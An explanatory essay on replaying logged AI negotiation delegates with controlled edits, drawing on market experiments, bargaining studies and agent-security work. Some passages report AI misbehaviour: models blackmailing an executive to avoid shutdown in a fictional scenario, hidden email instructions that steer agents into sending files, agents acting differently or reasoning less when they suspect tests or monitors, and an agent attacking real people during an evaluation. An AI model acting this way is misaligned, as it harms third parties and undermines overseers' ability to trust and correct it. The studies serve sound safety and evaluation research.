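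In their offers, sellers tended to move toward what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. Average final prices differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and deals where the buyer did. Requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't make agreements more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

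The bicycle delegate may write that the seller cares most about a quick sale even if the seller's hurry didn't affect its offer. To test this, the investigator can remove the seller's remark about moving house next week and see whether the offer changes. If it doesn't, the rule needs no term for the seller's hurry, even if the delegate often mentions it in its reasoning.

The first price anyone proposes does seem to belong in the rule. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price followed the first proposed price closely but was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. This is a correlation, and replay could test whether the opening price caused the difference in final prices. In the bicycle negotiation, the investigator would have to restart from round one with a different opening price, say $650, because every later offer in the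 log came after the $600 opening. If the delegate's offers rise with the opening price, a curve that starts from the delegate's own first offer might still fit each negotiation well, but it would predict a new one badly unless it also included the seller's opening price. How the seller words that price may also matter.

For negotiations over several terms, these results may even favor a simple description. Faratin and colleagues' framework lets an agent use a separate tactic for each term. Separate rules for warranty and price could predict a delegate's offers reasonably well if it concedes on the warranty without adjusting its price, though they seem crude for a delegate that trades a better warranty for a higher price. To tell which applies, the investigator can change only the other side's position on the warranty and see whether the delegate's next price changes.

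## What changed instructions and changed messages have shown

A user usually can't control the seller's prices or the deadline, but can rewrite the delegate's instructions or choose a different model. The seller can reword a message without changing the price. No published experiment appears to have made these changes partway through a logged negotiation and measured the effect on what the delegate would pay. The closest evidence comes from re-run markets and from bargaining experiments that varied what each side knew or could say.

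### Running the same market again

In two of Project Deal's four markets, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Its analysis amounts to fitting

price = item + market + x × (1 if Opus sells) + y × (1 if Opus buys) + error

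The item term accounts for price differences between items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and the market term accounts for differences between the four markets. Across 782 deals, x was $2.68 and y was −$2.45, both statistically significant. The average price was about $20, so having the stronger model was worth more than a tenth of that to either the buyer or the seller.

Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 out of 7 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Users are therefore unlikely to be able to tell from the deals alone that a delegate bargained badly.

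The broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, a gap ten times the average effect. In the $65 sale, the seller's delegate asked $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference. A lab-grown ruby had a similar gap, selling for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku, but Opus had asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked $40 and come down. Some of a model's advantage may therefore come from its opening price and the buyers it attracts, before any haggling. Anthropic warns that its estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

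A replay could isolate the effect of the haggling. An investigator would restore the bicycle sale to the moment after the $55 offer, then have Opus and Haiku each finish the sale as the seller many times. If Opus's final prices averaged $65 and Haiku's averaged $60, bargaining after that point would account for only $5 of the original price difference. But Haiku would start from an opening price of $75 that it might never have asked for, so the replay wouldn't show how it would have sold the bicycle from the beginning.

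The two all-Opus markets used the same models and instructions, so they can serve as a null edit. If the same item often sold for $20 more in one than in the other, a $27 gap on one bicycle would be weak evidence about Haiku.

### Aggressive and friendly instructions

Some participants in Project Deal asked their delegates to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which wasn't significant either. The delegates could follow instructions about style, since one haggled as a cowboy down on his luck at its user's request.

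This is weaker evidence against an effect of instructions than it may seem. The p-value for the $0.56 is 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly $4. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers about $3 on average, which is more than Opus saved them. Participants also chose their own instructions, so Anthropic was comparing people with different tastes. In the mixed markets, it had assigned the models at random. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

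Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes closer to a fair test of instructions because it changed them while keeping the same participants. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their AI delegates then pitched books, haggled and made deals on a trading floor. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

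Project Swap also measured how well delegates understood their users by comparing how each delegate and its user ranked ten books. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because delegates lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly. A delegate that refuses the same book in every replay may therefore be consistently wrong about what its user likes. Telling it to bargain differently wouldn't expose the mistake, but adding a fact about the user might.

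Both projects reran whole markets from the beginning. By the time two runs reach the same item, the interested buyers and the offers already made may differ, so the comparison measures an average effect rather than one delegate's rule. An average gain of $2.68 could come from a model that gets $2.68 more for every item, or from one that gets about $27 more for one item in ten and nothing extra for the rest.

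### Adding a fact to the instructions

Facts in the instructions may matter more than tone. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each side knew its own reservation price, and the researchers varied whether it also knew the other side's exact reservation price or only the range it was drawn from. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) has a similar design, in which matched runs differ only in a card listing what the agent knows.

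The table gives the buyer's average share of the available gains, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Both know the other's limit | Buyer knows only a range | Seller knows only a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

In every case, the side that knew less did better, probably because it opened more aggressively. Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite result. For a bag of rice, the seller's limit could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. A buyer that knew only this range would typically open about a fifth of the way up, at $1.38. If the seller's real limit was $1.65, the seller would lose money by accepting that offer. The buyer then conceded more than a fully informed buyer would, but it had started so low that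 it still finished ahead. About two-thirds of uninformed buyers opened below the seller's limit, while agents rarely opened beyond the other side's limit when both limits were known. Agents that knew the other side's limit while their own was hidden opened more gently and ended with softer offers.

If this carried over to the bicycle, telling the delegate that the seller would go down to $450 might lead it to pay more. An investigator would have to restart from round one to find out, because much of the effect comes from the opening offer and a later prefix already contains the $395. The result may also depend on the model, since it didn't appear in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that the researchers ran without reasoning, and each model faced only copies of itself.

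### Separating the user's influence from the seller's

When a delegate accepts a price, the user may want to know whether its instructions or the seller's sales talk led it to accept. Security researchers face a similar question when an agent reads an email and then prepares to send someone a file. The user may have asked for this, or an attacker may have hidden an instruction in the email.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent to the moment after outside content arrived and before the agent acted. It then re-runs the decision under four conditions, without carrying out the resulting actions. The system either keeps the user's request or masks it with a test prompt, and either keeps the outside content or cleans it. Cleaning removes embedded instructions but leaves information that the task needs. The earlier history, the tools and the model's settings stay the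 same.

If the agent still tries to send the file after the system cleans the email, the user's request probably explains the action. If it doesn't, the action depended on something in the email. The two replays with the request masked help confirm this by showing whether the email affects the action even without the user's request. None of the attacks in a standard simulated set succeeded against AgentSentry, and the agents still completed 76% of the users' tasks on average.

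The design needs a change to suit a delegate. If the investigator masked the whole request, the delegate would have no bicycle to buy and no $500 limit, so its answer to $480 would mean little. The investigator can instead mask one part of the user's input. In the earlier invented example, the round-four replays tested the seller's remark that $480 was final and the user's private remark about Saturday, but only separately. Suppose that with both remarks present, the delegate accepts in 92% of replays.

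| User's remark about Saturday | Seller's remark that the price is final | Accepts $480 | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 29% | $473 |
| Absent | Present | 66% | $485 |
| Present | Absent | 71% | $487 |
| Present | Present | 92% | $500 |

Assuming the acceptance curve keeps its shape, the seller's remark raises the delegate's price threshold by $12 or $13 with or without the user's remark about Saturday. It raises acceptance by 37 percentage points without the user's remark and by 21 points with it. The second increase is smaller only because acceptance was already high and had less room to rise. Comparing prices is therefore safer than comparing acceptance rates, which could wrongly suggest that the delegate resists the seller better when it knows about Saturday.

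Showing that two influences interact also takes more replays than showing that either exists. With 100 replays in each row, the 16-point difference between 37 and 21 has a margin of error of about 17 points.

Replacing the seller's remark with a neutral sentence of similar length is better than leaving a blank, because models can react to changes in layout, much as some react to the order of options. Deciding what to remove or replace is harder. An instruction hidden in an email has no authority over the agent, so AgentSentry can remove it. But a seller is entitled to say that the price is final, and a sensible buyer might take that into account. The four replays are not enough to determine whether the remark should have influenced the delegate, even if they show that it did.

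### Bargaining without messages

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate, on scales from 0 to 4, how honest each informed agent was about its limit and how readily each uninformed agent believed what it couldn't check. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller with a reservation price of $1.29 asked $1.95 and called it a fair price just above cost. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

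With GPT-5.2, this credulity does not seem to have cost the uninformed buyers money, because they did worse when the researchers re-ran the negotiations with prices alone and no messages. The researchers measured how far the final price was from the midpoint between the two limits, as a share of the gap between them. The uninformed buyer's price was below the midpoint by 17.8% of the gap with messages and by 9.5% without them. In the bicycle example, where the limits are $450 and $500, the buyer would pay about $466 with messages and about $470 without them. Removing messages made no significant difference for uninformed sellers.

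A delegate can therefore sound trusting and still bargain well, so the investigator should measure how much a message changes the price the delegate accepts. Three different models acting as judges also agreed less about credulity than about honesty, so transcript ratings of credulity are less reliable.

The experiment removed both sides' messages for the whole negotiation, so the offers could change too. The buyer may have done worse because it could no longer argue its own case. To separate this effect from that of the seller's claim, replays would need to keep the seller's price fixed, remove only the claim, and record whether the delegate accepts.

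In another experiment, Miceli-Barone and colleagues used two methods to train Qwen3-8B to maximize its profit as a buyer. When both sides knew each other's limits, removing the messages moved the price toward the seller by 16% of the gap for one trained buyer and 19% for the other, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The seller already knew the buyer's limit, so the messages couldn't have revealed it. This hints that the trained buyers' messages persuaded the seller without informing it, though the buyers may also have made different offers when they couldn't write messages. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, removing the messages almost eliminated one trained buyer's advantage but didn't change the other's.

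### Learning or gullibility

Suppose the bicycle's seller writes that another buyer is coming at six. The delegate can't check this, but if it's true, waiting is riskier. The delegate earlier estimated a 60% chance of a later deal at $455, which put its threshold at $473. If the message lowers that estimate to 30%, the threshold rises to 0.7 × $500 + 0.3 × $455, or $486.50. The reservation price is still $500, because the other buyer doesn't make the bicycle more useful to the user.

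The investigator can check this with the last-round ladder. The threshold should stay at $500 there despite the message, because there is no later deal to lose. If the threshold rises there too, the delegate may be taking the other buyer's interest as a sign that the bicycle is worth more, or it may be giving in to pressure.

A claim about the bicycle itself can properly change the reservation price. Suppose the user gave no limit and asked the delegate to judge what the bicycle is worth. The delegate thinks it is worth $580 with new gears and $480 with the original ones, and that 20% of such bicycles have new gears. Its reservation price is then 0.2 × $580 + 0.8 × $480, or $500. Now the seller claims that the gears are new. If every seller with new gears says so, and a fraction f of the others say so falsely, the chance that the claim is true is

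0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f)

When f is one half, the chance is one in three and the reservation price rises to about $513. When f is 1, every seller makes the claim, so it carries no information and the price should stay at $500. When f is 0, no seller lies and the price should rise to $580. A rise after the claim therefore doesn't prove that the delegate is gullible, because the delegate might have good reason to trust sellers.

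To distinguish learning from gullibility, the investigator has to keep the seller's words the same and change how much they reveal. One replay can add a private note from the marketplace that all sellers of this model claim to have fitted new gears, whether or not they have. Another can add a report of an inspection that found the original gears. The table gives the last-round thresholds for two extreme delegates, with f equal to one half when there is no note.

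| What the delegate reads | Weighs the evidence | Takes the seller's word |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | $500 | $500 |
| The seller's claim | $513 | $580 |
| The claim and the note | $500 | $580 |
| The claim and the inspection report | $480 | $580 |

A real delegate would probably fall between the two. If the claim raised its threshold to $540 and the note lowered it only to $520, the evidence wouldn't justify the remaining $20. The delegate might also have misunderstood the note, so the inspection report is worth testing in a separate set of replays. If the threshold falls to $480 with the report but stays at $520 with the note, the delegate can use direct evidence but doesn't recognize when a claim is uninformative.

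A delegate instructed to pay at most $500 has less freedom to act on what it learns. Even if the inspection confirmed that the gears were new, the delegate would have to ask the user to raise the limit before paying $513.

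## Whether a replay reproduces the original situation

A replay is informative only if the delegate faces the same negotiation as before, apart from the edit. This condition gets harder to meet with every turn after the edit, because the seller's logged replies were responses to offers that the delegate may no longer make.

### Who answers after the edit

The investigator can deal with this in four ways.

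| After the edit | What the replay can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the delegate's next move | How often the delegate accepts $470 in round four | Whether a counteroffer of $462 would have led to a sale |
| Keep the seller's logged replies | What the delegate does if the seller still asks $500 and then $480 | How the seller would have answered a different offer |
| Have a language model play the seller | How often a deal follows with the kind of seller the investigator describes | Whether the real seller was like that |
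| Restart the seller's own agent | How the two agents would probably have finished | What the seller's owner or another buyer would have done |

Stopping after one move is the most reliable option, because the investigator doesn't have to reconstruct anything that follows. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used this approach in a study of about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers kept a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply, to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions. This result may not carry over to negotiation, because a sale needs both sides to agree, whereas a single reply can count as misbehavior.

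The logged replies are useful for testing the delegate's concession rule, where the investigator wants the seller's prices to stay fixed, but much less useful for finding out whether a different offer would have secured the bicycle. The logged seller never accepts an offer, so the replay can end in a purchase only if the delegate accepts a price, and the replies run out after round four.

A marketplace that runs agents for both sides, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, could restart the seller's agent with its original instructions. It would also have to restore the other buyer's offer at the time it arrived. Even if the two agents agree on $465 in round five of a replay, the other buyer could have bought the bicycle first. To keep the seller's lowest price private, the marketplace could run the replays itself and report only how often the disputed offer led to a sale.

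### Inferring hidden conditions from the log

An investigator who doesn't have the seller's agent can still use the log to narrow down what the seller was like. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone do this for a mobile network. An operator tells a language model in plain words how to set up a base station. The model chooses the settings, receives measurements of speed and delay from the network, and writes a report. The operator then wants to know what report the model would have written if the instructions had been different.

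Farzaneh and colleagues treat the agent, the network and the report as one causal model. The instructions X lead to an action A, the action leads to the network's response Z, and the report Y depends on all three. The network's response is

Z = f(A, U)

where f is a simulator and U stands for hidden conditions, such as signal strength and traffic at the time. Their method has four steps:

1. Infer U from the logged action and response.
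2. Give the model the new instructions and let it choose an action, reusing its original random draws.
3. Run the simulator on the new action with the inferred U.
4. Have the model write a new report, again with its original draws.

The agent's software can store the model's draws, but nobody records the network's hidden conditions. So for the first step, the researchers ran the simulator many times under random conditions and trained a small neural network to infer the conditions that probably produced a given action and response.

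To check the method, the researchers needed to know what would really have happened under the new instructions. They used a detailed network emulator in place of a real network and re-ran it with those instructions and the same random seed. The method's own simulator was cruder and left out rapid changes in the signal. The table shows average errors over 100 test cases for the method and for two kinds of fresh re-run, both of which ignore the log.

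| Method | Throughput error | Delay error |
|---|---|---|
| Crude simulator with inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fresh re-run of the detailed emulator | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fresh re-run of the crude simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The fresh re-run of the emulator had nearly twice the method's throughput error, even though the emulator was the system the method was trying to imitate, because the traffic and signal conditions were new. When GPT-4 compared the reports with the true ones, it rated the method's report closest in 92 of 100 cases and the re-run's closest in the other eight. This supports the second view of replay, since evidence about the original occasion was more useful than a perfect copy of the system under new conditions.

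The method depends on a reasonable simulator. The method's errors fell as the researchers made the signal model more realistic, mostly in the early steps. Some error remained even when the simulator worked exactly like the emulator, because the method still had to estimate U.

### When the surroundings are a seller

A bicycle seller also has hidden conditions, such as a lowest acceptable price. Suppose the investigator thinks this floor is either $450 or $475, with equal probability before seeing the log. In simulations, a seller with a $450 floor asks prices like those in the log ($600, $540, $500 and $480) in 10% of runs, and a seller with a $475 floor does so in 20%. Given the log, the $475 floor is therefore twice as likely as the $450 one. If a seller with a $450 floor accepts an offer of $462 in 80% of runs and a seller with a $475 floor never does, the chance of a sale is one-third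 of 80%, or about 27%. Without the log, the estimate would have been 40%.

But the 10% and 20% come from the investigator's own simulator, and a simulated seller has no equivalent of the physics behind a network simulator. A patient seller with a $450 floor may ask the same prices as an impatient one with a $475 floor, just as the delegate's refusals fit several reservation prices. If the log fits both floors equally well, the estimate stays at 40%.

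Sellers also respond to what they believe about the buyer, and they may bluff. The signal conditions in the network experiment didn't depend on the operator's instructions, and the causal model relies on this. A seller's floor may also be independent of the user's instructions, but the seller's impression of how keen the buyer is can change with every message, so the investigator's f has to describe how the seller forms that impression. If the user kept the new instructions for later purchases, sellers who often met the delegate might learn what to expect and change their opening prices.

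The network agent acts once and gets one response, whereas each offer in a negotiation depends on the replies before it. Farzaneh and colleagues leave exchanges with several turns or several agents to future work.

### A set of possible outcomes

A single replay can look more certain than it is when the hidden conditions, U, are a guess. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different guesses of U and collect a set of possible reports. They add a new report if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to those already in the set, and they stop once the best report scores high enough. They tune these three thresholds on cases where they know the true answer.

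They prove that, at a confidence level chosen in advance, at most a share ε of the sets will lack an adequate answer. Suppose ε is 20% and 150 cases are used for tuning, as in their experiment. Thresholds with a true failure rate of 20% would fail in about 30 of those cases on average, and would fail in 20 or fewer only about 2% of the time. Thresholds that fail in just 20 cases are therefore probably good enough, although the method requires stronger evidence when it tries many combinations of thresholds. If no combination passes, the method returns no set.

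For an offer of $462, a set might contain a sale at $462, a sale at $470 and no sale. The user would at least know that the log isn't enough to determine the outcome. But the guarantee applies on average to cases like the ones used for tuning, and tuning requires known answers. The researchers got those answers by re-running the emulator with the same seed, which nobody can do with a human seller. A marketplace with agents on both sides could create cases with known answers by re-running both agents with stored random draws, though the guarantee wouldn't extend to negotiations with people.

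### Simulated sellers who are too agreeable

The easiest substitute for the seller is a language model instructed to play one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

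The simulated customers typically volunteered more information than people did and objected less when something went wrong. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. GPT-4o-mini, which *STRETCH the Boundaries* used as its simulated seller, scored 72 out of 100 on an index of realism, while people scored 93 when compared with other people.

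Better instructions may not solve this. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult retail tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

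These figures may not carry over to bargaining, because a customer and a service agent mostly want the same result, while a seller wants a higher price than the buyer does. If a simulated seller gives in too easily, the investigator may blame the delegate for losing a sale the real seller would never have agreed to.

The investigator can partly check the simulated seller against the log by restoring the negotiation to just before each of the real seller's replies and comparing the two sellers' prices. If the simulated seller usually asks $470 in round three, when the real seller asked $500, it concedes too readily. The bicycle log has only three such replies, which could expose a very bad simulator but are too few to show that one is accurate. For larger studies, Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks.

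### Editing the delegate's own words

Most of the edits so far have changed what the delegate reads. An investigator might also want to change something the delegate wrote, such as its round-three offer or a line of its private reasoning. These edits can be misleading, because the model might never have written the new words itself.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote some by hand and took others from different reasoning texts. They also had the model continue its own reasoning from the same point many times, and kept continuations with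 the desired meaning.

The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had larger, more consistent effects, and in some cases they stopped the blackmail completely. Handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding reasoning, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. The model's plan shifted right after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of its own, so much of the difference may lie in whether the change lasts.

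An investigator who replaces the delegate's $445 offer with $460 in round three may underestimate the effect of a higher offer. The delegate's reasoning still contains its case for $445, and it may return to that plan in round four. A better method is to replay round three until the delegate offers $460 unprompted, then continue from there. If this happens in 2% of replays, the investigator needs about 50 replays to get each usable starting point. The new offer also comes with new reasoning, so the investigator can't attribute everything that follows to the offer alone.

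Changing the seller's price from $480 to $470 is safer than editing the delegate's own words. The delegate didn't write the seller's messages, so the new price only has to be one that this seller could plausibly ask. Macar and colleagues didn't test edits to incoming messages, but they describe a clash between a model's reasoning and words that the model wouldn't have produced.

Deleting a thought can fail too, because the model may write it again. The researchers counted how many times they had to resample the reasoning before an idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while statements of a plan were harder to remove and affected it more. If an investigator deletes the delegate's remark that the seller will lower the price again, and the delegate repeats it two sentences later, an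 unchanged acceptance rate doesn't show that the remark was irrelevant.

Reasoning kept from the original run can also preserve the influence of something the investigator has removed. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint and moved it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So if the investigator removes the user's remark about Saturday but keeps the reasoning that followed it, the remark may still affect the decision. The replay should restart from a point before the delegate read the remark.

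### A changed model or changed data

The provider may have replaced the delegate's model by the time the user complains. Running the new version on the old prefix shows what the new version would do, but not why the old one refused $480. Even to predict the new version's behavior, the investigator needs to know how much the old prefix distorts the result.

Williams and colleagues separated this distortion from the effect of the re-running software. To measure the software's effect, they had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, answer prefixes from its own deployment and compared its behavior with real use, a large-scale null edit. To measure the effect of old prefixes, they also had it answer prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment. The software caused most of the largest errors. In the worst case, the replays predicted that a behavior would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but it occurred 35.2 times,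 a factor of 21. Without the software's contribution, no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replays' sampling software and the live service's, which they have since fixed. They were studying rare misbehavior rather than prices, but an investigator replaying a delegate would also do well to test the software first.

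Using the same model version may not be enough to reproduce the original situation. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behavior they tracked varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt and other settings may explain part of this variation, so the investigator needs the settings from the day of the negotiation.

Outside data changes as well. If the delegate looked up bicycle prices in round two, the same search today might return different prices. The replay can return the logged result when the delegate repeats a request, but the delegate may also make a new request, which has no logged result. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate results for new requests. They gave this simulator access to the original run, the files as they stood at the time, past results of similar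 requests and read-only versions of network services. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

A realistic result can still be wrong. If the simulator invents a recent sale at $460, the delegate may refuse $470 for a reason that didn't exist in the original negotiation.

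### When the delegate suspects a test

A delegate that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, perhaps by keeping more carefully to the user's limit. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

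Considering that it might be being tested doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's audits linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company revealed little about how those choices changed or by how much.

Models find it much harder to recognize replays of real conversations as tests than to recognize ordinary evaluations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behavior came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of ordinary evaluation. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. But GPT-5.2 is now an older model, and those replays left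 the prefix unedited. A replay of the bicycle negotiation adds an edit and perhaps a simulated seller, and either could make the replay easier to recognize as a test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. If haggling over a bicycle is enough to make the delegate suspect a test, it probably suspected one in the original negotiation too, so the replay still reproduces the original fairly well. If an unusually helpful seller or an oddly formatted announcement causes the suspicion, the replay differs from the original.

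To check whether the delegate suspects a test, the investigator can count how often it mentions one in null-edit replays and in edited ones. The investigator can also show the transcripts to a separate copy of the model and ask whether they come from a test, which is how *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures test awareness. The absence of any mention is weak evidence that the delegate did not suspect a test. 凤凰网 reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

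A replay can be informative even if the delegate suspects a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the evaluation in which the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the targets were real. A delegate that overspends in a replay because it thinks the seller is simulated could make the same mistake with a real seller and the user's money.
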